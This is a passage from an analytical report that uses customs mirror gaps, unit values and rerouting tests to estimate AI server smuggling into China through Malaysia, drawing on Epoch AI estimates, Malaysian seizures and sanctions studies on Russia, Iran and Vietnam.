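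The origin rule is also a problem for the smuggling explanation. Many Nvidia servers are built in Taiwan. If one reaches China through Malaysia, the Chinese importer should declare it as Taiwanese, so it will not count among China's imports from Malaysia. If importers followed the rule, the $3.8 billion consists of servers assembled or substantially transformed in Malaysia, and the comparison leaves out smuggled Taiwanese servers.

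The gap measures the diversion of Taiwanese servers only if the importers named Malaysia as the origin. They could have done so carelessly, by copying the supplier's address from an invoice, or on purpose, to conceal the supply chain. Fisman and Wei found that China made a similar mistake in the 1990s when it counted goods from elsewhere as imports from Hong Kong. Importers plausibly still do this, but we don't know how often, and the estimate of smuggling is sensitive to how often they do.

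### The same gap in ordinary goods

If recording practices are responsible, the gap should also appear in goods that nobody has a reason to smuggle, and to a large extent it does. China recorded $110.6 billion in imports from Malaysia across all goods in 2024, according to Trading Economics' *China Imports from Malaysia of Machinery, nuclear reactors, boilers*, which draws on Comtrade. Malaysia recorded only about $40 billion in exports to China that year. The ratio is around 2.8, and the gap of some $70 billion is far too large for smuggled AI chips to explain.

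This weakens the case for reading the full $3.2 billion gap as smuggling. If the ratio of 2.8 is normal for trade between these two countries, Malaysia's $0.6 billion of recorded server exports would correspond to about $1.7 billion of Chinese imports, and only $2.1 billion of the gap would be unusual.

Even $2.1 billion may be too high. The average for all goods includes palm oil and natural gas, which mostly ship directly to China. Electronics more often pass through dealers in Hong Kong and Singapore, so their normal ratio is probably above 2.8. Integrated circuits would make a better placebo, since they travel by similar routes and very few of them are controlled. Trading Economics' *China Imports from Malaysia of Electrical, electronic equipment* puts China's 2024 imports at $22.5 billion. If Malaysia recorded only about $3.6 billion in exports, the ratio for circuits would equal the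 ratio for servers, and the server gap would be unremarkable. The server gap would look very odd if Malaysia recorded $10 billion, because the ratio for circuits would then be under 2.3.

Other countries could serve as placebo partners. Vietnam was China's largest source under 8471.50 in 2023, with $1.79 billion, and Thailand supplied $192 million. A ratio of six in China's server trade with Vietnam would point to the way China records servers, though not conclusively, because smugglers may be using Vietnam too.

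The timing of the gap could help distinguish smuggled servers from H20 servers sold legally through Hong Kong. The United States blocked H20 sales to China between April and July 2025, and Epoch AI cites a Financial Times report that dealers smuggled over $1 billion in AI chips into China in those months. The gap should have shrunk during the block if it came mostly from legal H20 servers, and held steady or widened if it came from smuggled ones. Monthly figures are noisy, and some servers would have been in Hong Kong warehouses when the rule changed, which could blur the difference.

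The two customs offices may also have recorded the servers under different codes, which would be visible in the trade data for some codes but not others. China recorded $582 million of imports from Malaysia in 2024 under heading 8473, which covers computer parts. If Malaysian exporters had declared $1.6 billion of servers a year as parts, Malaysia's recorded exports of parts to China would be several times larger than China's recorded imports of them, the reverse of the usual pattern between the two countries. But if they had declared the servers as integrated circuits, the extra $1.6 billion would be only 7% of what China records from Malaysia under that heading, too little to distinguish from the ordinary discrepancy.

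### Thirty servers declared as electric components

Malaysian customs officers have found false labels of this kind. On 15 October 2026, officers inspecting the free trade zone at Kuala Lumpur's main airport found 30 servers with advanced AI chips, worth about 50 million ringgit ($12.2 million), that the shipper had declared as electric components. Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026), an Associated Press report, says that the servers had come from one Asian country and were about to leave for another without the required permit. In June, officers at the same airport had seized 72 servers worth 52.9 million ringgit (S$16.7 million) that the shipper had called "computer components", according to The Straits Times' *Malaysian Customs seizes AI chips worth $16.7m at Kuala Lumpur airport* (2026).

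Customs officials would not disclose where the October shipment came from or where it was going, so it is not evidence of smuggling to China in particular. They had made no arrests when they announced the seizure, according to *Malaysia seized $12 million in AI servers* (Popular AI, 2026), and no court has tested their account.

The shipment still illustrates how a false declaration would create a mirror gap. Imagine that the servers had been bound for China, that the importer there had declared them correctly with Malaysia as the origin, and that the officers had missed them. If Malaysia had counted the shipment as an export, the entries would have been:

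| | Malaysia's exports to China | China's imports from Malaysia | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Servers | $0 | $12.2 million | +$12.2 million |
| Electric components | $12.2 million | $0 | −$12.2 million |

The gap for all goods together would be zero, and an analyst could look for the negative entry under components.

These servers, however, were passing through a free zone. Trade totals leave out goods in transit, so Malaysia might not have counted the shipment under any code. The server gap would still be $12.2 million, but there would be no negative entry. The false label would then have no effect on the statistics, and its only use would be to get the servers past the permit check, which has applied to transit and to free zones since 2025.

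Malaysian officials suspect that one network was behind the October shipment and four others in 2026, together worth more than 100 million ringgit, or about $24 million. That is about 1.5% of the average yearly gap in 2024–25. The years differ, and customs may have caught other smugglers, but if most of the gap is smuggling, these seizures stopped only a small share of it.

Malaysia can find out what happened much more easily than outsiders can. Its trade ministry said on 13 November 2026 that it was checking with customs whether companies had re-exported any of the chips they had imported (Teoh 2026, *Malaysia says it is working with S'pore, US to curb chip smuggling*). Six days later a deputy trade minister, Sim Tze Tzin, told parliament that Malaysia would conduct its own review under domestic law (Alhadjri and Zain 2026, *Malaysia to review AI chip shipments for illegal re-exports, says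 deputy minister*). Customs can search individual declarations for servers that went to Hong Kong or Singapore, or for unusually valuable "components". Since July 2025 companies have also had to file an assessment form before sending out chips that may be controlled. According to Popular AI, they must give the chip model, the onward destination and the end user.

Those forms cover only the last few months of Juniewicz's period, and undeclared shipments have no form. Malaysia also requires no licence to import AI chips, and Teoh writes that its data centres do not have to disclose their end users. The review therefore has no existing register of the chips that entered the country.

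### How much smuggling other estimates imply

In April 2026, Epoch AI used a different method to estimate all chip smuggling into China, combining a model of how chips leave legitimate supply chains with a model of how dealers sell them in China. Its median estimate was 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median would be about a third of China's total AI computing power.

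The diversion model starts from indictments and news investigations. Epoch AI's table of cases adds up to about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents, and two companies, Super Micro and Megaspeed, account for almost 90% of that. The model first reduces the total, because some allegations may be false and some of the chips may never have reached China. It then divides the result by the assumed share of smuggling that investigators or journalists have detected.

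The calculation can be approximated using middle values for each input. Counting three quarters of the Super Micro chips, half of the Megaspeed chips and all of the others gives about 190,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI assumes that reporting is about 80% accurate, which lowers the figure to about 150,000. Dividing by a detection rate of 25% gives roughly 600,000. The model instead draws each input at random from a range, many times over, and its median estimate is 530,000.

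The detection rate matters most and has the least evidence behind it. Epoch AI drew on studies of tax evasion and corporate fraud, where authorities detect about 25% and 33% of cases respectively. Its main text gives a 90% interval of 10–80%, but a footnote gives 10–60%. With the same 150,000 chips, a rate of 10% implies 1.5 million smuggled and a rate of 60% implies 250,000. Epoch AI sets its rate higher than the rates for some other illicit flows because catching a repeat offender also exposes earlier shipments. That is reasonable, but it does not narrow the range much.

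The resale model multiplies the number of dealers in China by the number of chips each sells in a year. The assumed number of dealers is 38 to 150 for 2024 and 20 to 200 for 2025. Most dealers sell between 204 and 12,000 chips a year, with a higher ceiling during the H20 ban, when one dealer reportedly sold almost $400 million worth. The model then adds chips that buyers obtained without a dealer, assuming that about 82% go through dealers. The median estimate is 700,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% interval of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

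Epoch AI averages the random draws from the two models, giving more weight to diversion. Averaging makes the final interval narrower than either original. The narrower interval is justified if the models' errors are independent, but some cases appear in both tables, so it may be too narrow.

Two earlier estimates are lower. Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, put the number of chips smuggled in 2024 at about 140,000. Aqib Zakaria of ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, took that figure as a starting point and projected volumes for 2025. Epoch AI sets them beside its own estimates, with 90% intervals in brackets:

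| | CNAS for 2024, ChinaTalk for 2025 | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|
| Chips, 2024 | 136,000 (17,000–772,000) | 169,000 (66,000–440,000) |
| Chips, 2025 | 216,000 (123,000–388,000) | 280,000 (110,000–751,000) |
| H100-equivalents, 2024 | 103,000 (13,000–599,000) | 159,000 (64,000–419,000) |
| H100-equivalents, 2025 | 312,000 (176,000–565,000) | 480,000 (189,000–1.3 million) |
| H100-equivalents, both years | 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million) | 663,000 (294,000–1.6 million) |

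The chip counts are fairly close, but Epoch AI's totals for computing power are higher, mainly because it assumes that smugglers moved more H100s and H200s and fewer of the older A100s in 2024, and more of the newer B200s and B300s in 2025.

The agreement among the three estimates is weaker evidence than it appears, because ChinaTalk built on the CNAS estimate and Epoch AI drew on it for the resale model. If CNAS misjudged the number of dealers or their sales, all three estimates are wrong in the same direction.

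Grunewald (2026), in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, notes that Nvidia now says it has located "substantially" all of the Megaspeed chips that an earlier audit could not find, though it has not published a count. Epoch AI's model already allowed for the possibility that none of them had reached China. But Grunewald also cites a report in The Information that a former Megaspeed executive helped arrange shipments of about 240,000 banned chips, worth at least $7.5 billion, into China. The report is based on two people who know her. That is more than all the cases in Epoch AI's table combined, and it is unclear how much the two overlap.

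### From dollars to chips

The trade data are useful here because they come from customs declarations and don't depend on guesses about detection rates or dealers. Comparing them with these estimates requires assuming a price per H100-equivalent, and Epoch AI's cases suggest a range of prices. The calculation below also assumes that all the missing exports are AI servers. It applies each price to the full gap and to the $2.1 billion that remains after allowing for the normal discrepancy between Malaysian and Chinese records.

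| Price per H100-equivalent | Where the price comes from | $3.2 billion buys | $2.1 billion buys |
|---|---|---|---|
| $17,700 | Super Micro case: $2.5 billion for about 141,000 H100-equivalents, half of the chips B200s | 180,000 | 120,000 |
| $25,000 | Two cases involving only H100s, at the manufacturer's price | 128,000 | 84,000 |
| $50,000 | A $120 million black-market order for 2,400 chips | 64,000 | 42,000 |

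The B200 lowers the price per H100-equivalent because it delivers more computing power per dollar. It is hard to know which price Chinese importers declared. They should have declared what they paid, which suggests they declared the black-market price, but declaring less would have saved them import tax.

The full gap corresponds to 64,000–180,000 H100-equivalents, or 10–27% of Epoch AI's median estimate, and the smaller gap to 6–18%. Every figure in the table is below the bottom of Epoch AI's interval. The two are consistent because Malaysia is only one route into China, and the gap excludes any server that the Chinese importer also concealed or attributed to another country.

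The comparison therefore cannot confirm the estimate of 660,000, since it would fit a total of 300,000 or 1.5 million about equally well. If the gap survives the tests with Hong Kong's statistics and with unrestricted goods, however, it would make very low totals, such as a few thousand smuggled chips, implausible. Adding the Malaysian figure to Epoch AI's total could count the same chips twice, because that total is already meant to cover all routes.

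Alleged shipments in the Super Micro case could help show how much the Chinese records miss. US prosecutors allege that at least $510 million of servers reached China in April and May 2025. If China's recorded server imports from all countries show no increase of that size around those months, Chinese buyers are hiding smuggled servers from their own customs service or declaring them as something else. The mirror gap would then badly understate the smuggling. If the increase does appear, the country of origin that the buyers declared would indicate where to look for other smuggled servers.

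## Unit values: prices that do not fit the declared goods

China's $3.8 billion of recorded server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25 would pay for 9,500 AI servers at $400,000 each, or 380,000 ordinary servers at $10,000 each. The two kinds share an HS code, but customs declarations usually give quantity as well as value, so the average price can show which kind made up most of the trade. The average price is less useful for telling smuggled H100 servers from legal H20 servers, since both cost far more than an ordinary server.

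Economists call such an average a unit value. It comes in two versions:

unit value per item = declared value / number of items

unit value per kilogram = declared value / net weight

A price per item is easier to interpret than a price per kilogram, but customs offices record weights more consistently than item counts. *Russian CHP Imports Tracker* (Risinger and Hilgenstock, 2026) covers 50 types of war-critical goods that Russia imports, with item counts for about 76% of the trade by value and weights for about 97%. Using weight narrows the price gap between AI servers and ordinary ones. If an AI server weighs 130 kg and an ordinary one 25 kg, a 40-fold difference in price per item becomes less than eightfold per kilogram.

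### What an unusual price can mean

When importers undervalue goods to save tax, both unit values fall. Trade restrictions can also give traders a reason to undervalue goods. For example, EU sanctions ban exports of some luxury goods to Russia only above a certain price, typically €300. *Decision to leave* (Chupilkin, Javorcik and colleagues, 2024) found that the prices of Western-branded luxury goods rose less than those of other Western-branded goods, and suggests that traders may have declared lower values to stay under the limit. Another possible explanation is that traders stopped shipping the more expensive items.

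When AI servers are declared under a false product code as components, the average price of components rises, and the average price of servers falls because some of the most expensive ones are missing. The rise in component prices can be hard to see. The 30 servers that Malaysian customs seized in October 2026 were worth $12.2 million and weighed about four tonnes. If a country exported 1,000 tonnes of components a month at $100 per kilogram, adding those servers would raise the average price by only 12%.

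*The Eurasian roundabout* (Chupilkin, Javorcik and Plekhanov, 2023) looked for false codes in exports to Russia and its neighbours by checking unsanctioned products that share a four-digit heading with sanctioned ones, such as dental X-ray machines, which are similar to sanctioned non-medical ones. It found only weak signs of mislabelling, but it compared trade values, not prices. Reports in 2026, such as The Information's *How Smugglers Get Expensive Memory Chips to China from South Korea*, describe restricted memory being shipped with cheap processors, which should raise the price of the declared goods without changing their code.

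A high unit value can also be genuine, because buyers pay a premium when goods are scarce or when the seller wants compensation for legal risk.

| Cause | Price per item | Price per kilogram |
|---|---|---|
| Undervaluation | Down | Down |
| AI servers declared as components, at their true value | Up for components, down for servers | Up for components, down for servers |
| Premium for scarce or risky goods | Up | Up |

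A price premium and a false product code can both raise the average unit value in national totals, so an analyst needs shipment-level records to tell them apart. A premium should raise prices across all trade with the restricted buyer, while a false code should produce a few very expensive entries among normal ones.

A careful smuggler can also avoid an unusual price per item. If the dealer declares 30 AI servers as 30 ordinary ones at $10,000 each, the price per item looks normal. But with the weights assumed above, the price per kilogram would be $77 instead of the usual $400. The dealer could lie about the weight too, but an airline has its own reasons to weigh the cargo.

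### What Russia has paid for sanctioned goods

Most of the evidence on premiums comes from trade with Russia. Western governments restricted exports of thousands of products to Russia in 2022, but China and Turkey did not. *From Sanctions to Price Surges*, by Korhonen and Simola (2025) of the Bank of Finland's Institute for Emerging Economies (BOFIT), compares the prices of sanctioned and unsanctioned goods before and after the invasion of Ukraine. For China and Turkey, it also compares exports to Russia with exports to other destinations.

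The median price of sanctioned goods that China sold to Russia rose by 87% between 2021 and 2024, against 9% for similar goods that it sold elsewhere. The price for Russia therefore rose by about 72% relative to the price for other buyers (1.87 / 1.09 = 1.72). News reports differ on what the 9% measures. *Despite their ‘no limits’ friendship, Russia is paying a nearly 90% markup* (Ma, 2025) describes it as the increase in what other countries charged Russia. *China Hikes Prices on Dual-Use Goods Exports to Russia* (The Moscow Times, 2025) describes it as the increase in what China charged other buyers. The second reading fits the study's design better, and it also fits RBC-Ukraine's report that the median price of controlled goods from all suppliers rose by 75%.

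For example, the value of China's ball bearing exports to Russia rose by 76% while the quantity fell by 13%, so their unit value doubled (1.76 / 0.87 = 2.02). The unit value of tapered roller bearings nearly quadrupled.

The size of the premium depends heavily on the benchmark. Risinger and Hilgenstock define it as the price Russia pays divided by the price others pay, minus one. They put it at around 300% in 2025 when they compared what Russia and other customers pay China, but below 50% for most of the war when they compared what Russia pays all its suppliers with the world price. Both estimates can be true. For example, if China sells a part to others for $10 and to Russia for $40, the first premium is 300%. If the average world price is $30, because Western versions cost more, the second premium on the same part is 33%.

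This example also shows why the larger figure may not be a penalty. Russian factories might be buying better parts than China's other customers do. Russia already paid China a premium in 2021, before most of the sanctions, and Risinger and Hilgenstock make no claim about what caused the premium to grow.

To separate price from quality, it helps to follow the same brand over time. Chupilkin, Javorcik and colleagues had Russian import records from 2016 to 2023 that named the trademark on each shipment. They compared Western brands with Chinese and other neutral brands of the same product in the same month:

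ln (unit value) = β × (after March 2022) × (Western brand) + fixed effects + error

The fixed effects remove permanent differences between brands and anything that changes the price of a whole product in a given month. β therefore measures how much more the price of Western brands rose than that of other brands. This difference averaged almost 20%, and the monthly estimates level off at around 25% from mid-2023. More firms were importing Western brands than before, which makes it doubtful that Russian importers with monopoly power explain the increase. The increase was also fairly similar for sanctioned and unsanctioned goods, which suggests that buyers were paying for the indirect route.

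In *Trading around Geopolitics*, Corsetti, Demir and Javorcik (2026) compared what the same Turkish firm charged for the same product in Russia and elsewhere, excluding re-exports. For firms that sold to Russia both before and after the invasion, the value of sanctioned exports rose by 0.343 log points and the quantity by 0.296. The difference, 0.047, is a price increase of about 5%. The same calculation gives an increase of less than 1% for unsanctioned goods. A further test that removes changes in production costs gave similar results, so Corsetti and colleagues attribute the price increase on sanctioned goods to higher profit margins.

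The 5% estimate is far below BOFIT's for Turkey, where prices of sanctioned goods rose by 25–55% relative to other exports. The two could differ because BOFIT looked at machinery, while Corsetti and colleagues looked at all sanctioned products. Much of BOFIT's increase may also come from new sellers and more expensive models, which a study that follows the same firms selling the same products leaves out.

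A change in suppliers can also hide part of a price increase. *Working Around Sanctions* (Emlinger and Lefebvre, 2025) found that in 2021 goods from the countries that later imposed sanctions cost Russia on average 78% more than the same products from elsewhere. Switching to cheaper suppliers helped limit the rise in Russia's average import price to 15.7% between the first and second quarters of 2022. With the pre-war mix of products and suppliers, prices would have risen by more than 50% during 2022. Within each product and country of origin, prices rose by 13% on average and by 122% for goods on the EU's list of battlefield priorities.

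Emlinger and Lefebvre attribute about 3 percentage points of the 13% to freight and insurance, and most of the rest to sellers' margins. They estimate freight by comparing Russia's import values with its partners' export values. For battlefield goods from countries without sanctions, the ratio of import to export values rose by 53%. Some of that increase may be freight, but exporters who understated values to their own customs offices would also raise the ratio.

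### Why a high price can mean that controls work

If a buyer has a fixed budget, an 87% price increase cuts what it can buy by 47% (1 − 1 / 1.87). Russia, for example, spent 76% more on ball bearings from China and received fewer of them. A Western sanctions official quoted by The Moscow Times makes this argument about sensitive technology in general. Emlinger and Lefebvre likewise argue that sanctions by only some countries can rarely stop imports completely, and that their cost to Russia is the higher prices.

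Prices alone can't establish this, because they also rise when demand rises. Russia's arms factories wanted more components after 2022 and would have bid up the price even without sanctions. The quantity sold helps to distinguish the two causes, because reduced supply raises the price and lowers the quantity, while higher demand raises both. The quantity has to be added up across all suppliers, because a Turkish firm whose German competitor has left the market will sell more at a higher price even if Russia is getting less overall.

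The combined evidence suggests that the controls on Russia worked to some extent. *Trade sanctions*, a 2025 BOFIT paper, finds that Russia's total imports of sanctioned products fell by 27% through 2023 despite rerouting, and that output fell by 14% at firms that had depended on those products. *The Effects of Economic Sanctions on Russia* (Simola, 2026) cites Russian surveys which found that replacements were often worse as well as more expensive.

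AI chips seem to carry a premium too. The black-market order from the previous section was priced at $50,000 per H100, about twice the manufacturer's price, so $1 billion would buy 20,000 chips instead of 40,000. The premium also gives smugglers a reason to continue, and we cannot tell from it how many chips got through.

The premium may also be missing from most of the trade data. If a Malaysian dealer buys servers at the normal price and a middleman in Hong Kong doubles it, Taiwan's export records and Malaysia's import records will show the normal price. Only China's import records could show the premium, and only if the buyer declares it. A normal price in the exporter's data therefore does not show that the controls have failed.

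### Estimating the share of AI servers from an average price

The 30 servers seized in October were worth about $407,000 each, going by the total in Fortune. Take $400,000 as the price of an AI server (A) and $10,000 as the price of an ordinary one (P), and suppose the average under the code (U) is $49,000. If m is the share of servers that are AI servers, then:

U = m × A + (1 − m) × P

m = (U − P) / (A − P) = 39,000 / 390,000 = 10%

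AI share of value = m × A / U = 40,000 / 49,000 = 82%

So one server in ten is an AI server, and those account for most of the money. The result depends on both assumed prices, but not equally. The table keeps the average at $49,000 and changes the assumptions:

| Ordinary server | AI server | AI share of servers | AI share of value |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5,000 | $400,000 | 11% | 91% |
| $10,000 | $400,000 | 10% | 82% |
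| $20,000 | $400,000 | 8% | 62% |
| $30,000 | $400,000 | 5% | 42% |
| $10,000 | $180,000 | 23% | 84% |

The last row uses the approximate value per server in Malaysia's June seizure. Cutting the assumed price of an AI server by more than half doubles the estimated number of AI servers but barely changes their share of the value. The assumed price of ordinary servers affects that share much more, and it is hard to estimate because the category includes everything from basic web servers to large database machines.

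The price of ordinary servers also changes over time. Memory is a large part of a server's cost, and it became much more expensive in 2026. Suppose a country imports no AI servers, and higher memory prices raise the price of its ordinary servers from $10,000 to $15,000. An analyst who still assumes $10,000 would wrongly conclude that 1.3% of the servers are AI servers and that they make up 34% of the value.

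Memory prices affect every route, so the obvious correction is to update P every month from a route that carries few AI servers. Such routes are getting harder to find as more countries build AI data centres. The method works best where the suspected share is large. For example, no plausible price for an ordinary server can explain an average of $300,000.

### Missing quantities, new chips and prices set within a company

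Many trade records give a weight but no item count. Chupilkin, Javorcik and colleagues had weights for more than 99% of their observations but counts for only 42.6%, so they used counts for products that had them and weights for the rest. This works for comparing brands of one product within Russia's own data. Comparing countries this way is riskier, because one customs office may report servers by the item and another by the kilogram. Offices may also define an item differently. For example, Nvidia sells racks that hold 72 chips, and one office might count a rack as a single machine while another counts every server inside it.

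Researchers must also handle typing errors, such as a count entered in thousands. Risinger and Hilgenstock cap every price at the 90th percentile of world prices for that month. This is sensible for measuring a typical premium, but it could hide AI servers, because a route that carries mostly AI servers has the kind of extreme price that the cap removes.

New generations of chips cause a problem similar to the one caused by memory prices. If a new model raises the price of an AI server from $400,000 to $500,000, the average in the example rises from $49,000 to $59,000. An analyst using the old price would think the AI share of servers had grown from 10% to almost 13%, when only the model had changed. New models also make a black-market premium difficult to measure, because a Chinese import price of $500,000 could be for a marked-up old server or a new one at the normal price.

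Finally, some declared prices are not market prices. When a company ships a server to its own foreign subsidiary, it sets the price itself, often with taxes in mind. Geourjon and colleagues list this practice, called transfer pricing, as one reason imports are overvalued, but it can also make them undervalued. If a manufacturer charges its Malaysian subsidiary $300,000 for a $400,000 server, the import looks undervalued by a quarter, although the company may have broken no rule. An investigator can see from the individual declaration that the buyer and seller belong to the same group, but not from national totals.

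## Rerouting through third countries

Unit values can help identify what is in a shipment. To find out where it ended up, economists look for changes in trade routes, because a trader who cannot sell directly to a restricted buyer may go through a third country. If an AI server travels from Taiwan to Malaysia and then to China, Taiwan records an export to Malaysia, and Malaysia should record an export to China.

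A surge on either leg is easy to spot but hard to interpret, because at least four different things can cause it:

| Cause | Example | Taiwan to Malaysia | Malaysia to China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illegal transshipment | A dealer sends H100 servers on to Shenzhen without a US licence | Up | Up if declared, unchanged if not |
| Lawful re-export | A distributor sends H20 servers on to Shenzhen in 2024 | Up | Up |
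| A new supplier | A Malaysian factory sells China servers with uncontrolled chips, replacing ones it can no longer buy | Unchanged, apart from parts | Up |
| Local demand | A data centre in Johor buys H100 servers and keeps them | Up | Unchanged |

National totals can't be used to distinguish a smuggler who truthfully declares the servers to Malaysian customs from the H20 distributor, or a smuggler who declares nothing from the data centre.

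### Difference-in-differences

The standard test for rerouting is difference-in-differences. It applies the placebo comparison from the section on mirror gaps to the trade itself: did restricted goods grow more than similar unrestricted ones after the control began? Here is an invented example for a country between the exporter and the restricted buyer:

| | Before | After | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
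| First leg, restricted goods | $100 million | $300 million | 3× |
| First leg, similar unrestricted goods | $200 million | $300 million | 1.5× |
| Second leg, restricted goods | $20 million | $120 million | 6× |
| Second leg, similar unrestricted goods | $40 million | $60 million | 1.5× |

On the first leg, restricted trade tripled while unrestricted trade grew by half. At the unrestricted rate, restricted trade would have reached $150 million instead of $300 million, so $150 million is unexplained. On the second leg, the growth factor for restricted trade was four times that for unrestricted trade. At the unrestricted rate, restricted trade would have reached $30 million instead of $120 million, so $90 million is unexplained. The remaining $60 million of the first leg's unexplained goods either stayed in the third country or left it unrecorded.

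Most studies run the same comparison in logarithms. For the first leg:

(ln 300 − ln 100) − (ln 300 − ln 200) = ln 2 = 0.69

The test assumes that both groups of goods would have grown at the same rate without the control. Researchers can check whether they grew at the same rate before the control, but not whether they would have continued to. This is a serious problem for AI servers, because worldwide demand for them began growing rapidly at about the time the controls began.

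A third comparison, with the exporter's other destinations, removes the effect of a worldwide boom. If restricted goods also grew 1.6 times as much as unrestricted goods in the exporter's trade with the rest of the world, the unusual growth on the first leg is only 2 / 1.6 = 1.25. This triple difference can't remove the effect of a boom in AI data centres specific to Malaysia.

Broad product codes cause the opposite error. If controlled goods make up 20% of the trade under a code and triple while the rest stays the same, the total rises by only 40%. Hayakawa accepts this bias towards zero in *The Trade Effects of the US Export Control Regulations* (2024) because customs codes don't separate controlled chips from the rest. He still finds that US processor exports to China fell after October 2022. Taiwan's exports of its main type of chip did not change significantly, which could mean that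 the rules had little effect or that trade in uncontrolled chips hid the effect. Hayakawa counts Hong Kong as part of China, so a shipment that switches from Shenzhen to Hong Kong does not appear as a fall in exports to China.

### Tariff evasion in Hong Kong and new customers for Iran

Much trade through a hub like Hong Kong is ordinary business. Dealers there match buyers with sellers, and combining small shipments saves on transport. To isolate the part that serves tariff evasion, Fisman, Moustakerski and Wei (2008), in *Outsourcing Tariff Evasion*, calculated for each product the share of exports to China that went through Hong Kong:

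indirect share = exports via Hong Kong / (exports via Hong Kong + direct exports)

The data cover exports to China from 29 countries between 1996 and 2001. China charged the same tariff on direct and indirect shipments, so an honest importer gained no tax advantage by routing goods through Hong Kong. Yet each additional percentage point of tariff was associated with a 0.29 percentage point increase in the share of exports sent through Hong Kong. A tariff of 19%, about the average, would add 5.5 points to that share, almost a quarter of its 23% average.

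The estimated effect was smaller when Fisman and colleagues followed the same products over time. The coefficient fell to 0.11 or 0.17, depending on the method. At those values, evasion would account for roughly 9% or 14% of the indirect trade.

Two placebo tests support their interpretation. The tariff had no significant effect on the route for products that almost always entered China duty-free, but it had a large effect for products that rarely did. An earlier version, *Offshoring Tariff Evasion*, also examined exports through Singapore, which offered less scope for evasion, and found no link between those exports and tariffs.

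Exporters can also redirect trade openly, by selling to countries that have not imposed restrictions. The United States, the European Union, Canada and Australia restricted imports of Iranian goods in March 2008. In *Sanctions and export deflection*, Haidar (2017) tracked Iran's exporters through 1.81 million non-oil customs transactions between 2006 and 2011. About two-thirds of the value of exports lost to the sanctions was redirected to countries without sanctions.

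The exporters cut their prices and sold larger quantities in the new markets. They were also more likely to move sales to a country where they already had customers. This fits a genuine search for new buyers, and Haidar calls it deflection.

Some of the deflected goods may have travelled further, though. Haidar notes that the United Arab Emirates served as an unofficial conduit to countries that had imposed sanctions on Iran. Iranian customs recorded the country the exporter shipped to, so a carpet that went to Dubai and then to New York would count as a sale to the Emirates. The close match between Iran's data and its partners' import records confirms only that the goods reached their first stop.

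### Goods for Central Asia that disappeared on the way

After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, European exports to Russia fell sharply while exports to Russia's neighbours soared. Brookings' *Transshipments from the EU to Russia* argues that the increase was too large to come from demand in Central Asia and the Caucasus, but calls the evidence circumstantial. The argument is persuasive for a small economy like Kyrgyzstan's but weaker for Malaysia, where a few large data centres could legitimately buy billions of dollars' worth of servers.

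Chupilkin, Javorcik and Plekhanov (2024), in *Lost in transit and other ways of working around trade sanctions*, tested both legs with monthly data from 2017 to 2023. They focused on Armenia, Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan, which belong to a customs union with Russia, so goods can move between them with few checks. Their basic regression for the first leg is a triple difference:

ln exports = β × (after sanctions) × (sanctioned product) × (destination) + fixed effects + error

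Here β measures how much more exports of sanctioned products changed than exports of other products, relative to the same comparison for the rest of the world. The main results were:

| Trade flow | Change for sanctioned goods relative to unsanctioned goods |
|---|---|
| EU and UK to Russia | Down by 0.3 to 2.2 log points (26–89%) |
| EU and UK to the three neighbours | Up by about 25–45% |
| The three neighbours to Russia | Up by 1.2 log points (a factor of 3.3) |

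Sanctioned and unsanctioned goods followed similar trends before March 2022. The new routes appeared within two to four months, so they are hard to attribute to slow growth in local demand.

The increase in exports of sanctioned goods to the three neighbours equalled only about 10% of the fall in direct European exports to Russia. China and Turkey replaced more of the lost trade by selling Russia their own goods. For some products, however, rerouting replaced most of the lost trade. The increase in laptop exports to the neighbours, for example, was larger than the fall in laptop exports to Russia.

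Roughly half of the abnormal exports to the three countries never appeared in their import records. A truck from Germany to Kyrgyzstan can cross Russia on the way. If the driver unloads in Moscow, Germany has recorded an export to Kyrgyzstan, but Kyrgyzstan records neither an import nor a later export to Russia. The only trace in the data is the negative mirror gap that a false destination produces.

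Chupilkin and colleagues looked for rerouting by comparing recorded imports with recorded exports. For one category of vehicle parts, Armenia and Kyrgyzstan recorded imports equal to between 89% and 110% of the exports the EU and UK reported in 2017–21. In 2022 the figure fell to 30%. Across all goods, more than $2 billion of reported exports to the three countries did not appear in their import records in each of 2022 and 2023.

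Poor record-keeping is an unlikely explanation, because the ratio had been stable for years and fell further for sanctioned goods. India, a placebo partner that trades with both the EU and Russia but has no border with the customs union, showed no significant increase in missing goods. After the EU restricted the transit of dual-use goods (civilian goods with military uses) through Russia in February 2023, losses of those goods declined somewhat relative to other goods.

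AI servers usually travel by air, which makes them harder to divert in transit, but a cargo plane can stop in Hong Kong on the way to Kuala Lumpur. If a dealer unloaded the servers there, Taiwan's recorded exports to Malaysia would exceed Malaysia's recorded imports of Taiwanese servers. Resales to Malaysia by dealers in Singapore would have the opposite effect. An analyst could therefore check for diverted servers by comparing these two records before comparing Malaysia's trade data with China's.

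### Why firm-level data shrank Vietnam's rerouting

After the United States put new tariffs on Chinese goods in 2018, Vietnam imported more from China and exported more to the United States. Some firms relabelled Chinese goods as Vietnamese to avoid the tariffs, but others moved production to Vietnam and imported parts from China. *Exports in Disguise?*, by Iyoha, Malesky and colleagues, uses records of individual shipments to tell the two apart.

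They count trade as rerouted when the same eight-digit product enters from China and leaves for the United States in the same quarter. The rerouted amount is the smaller of the two flows:

rerouted value = min (exports to the US, imports from China)

Estimates of rerouting through Vietnam depend on whether researchers match imports from China with exports to the United States across the whole country, within a province or within a firm. For example, in 2021, clothing manufacturers in two provinces imported wool yarn from China, while a Swiss-owned factory in a third province made most of the wool yarn that Vietnam exported to the United States. Matching across the whole country would wrongly label this as rerouting, but matching within provinces would not.

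| Where the two flows must match | Share of 2021 exports to the US counted as rerouted |
|---|---|
| Anywhere in Vietnam | 18.2% |
| The same province | 7.4% |
| The same firm | 1.8% |

An earlier account of the research, *Trade Rerouting during the US–China Trade War* (2025), gave slightly lower figures of 16.5%, 6.5% and 1.7%, with the same tenfold difference.

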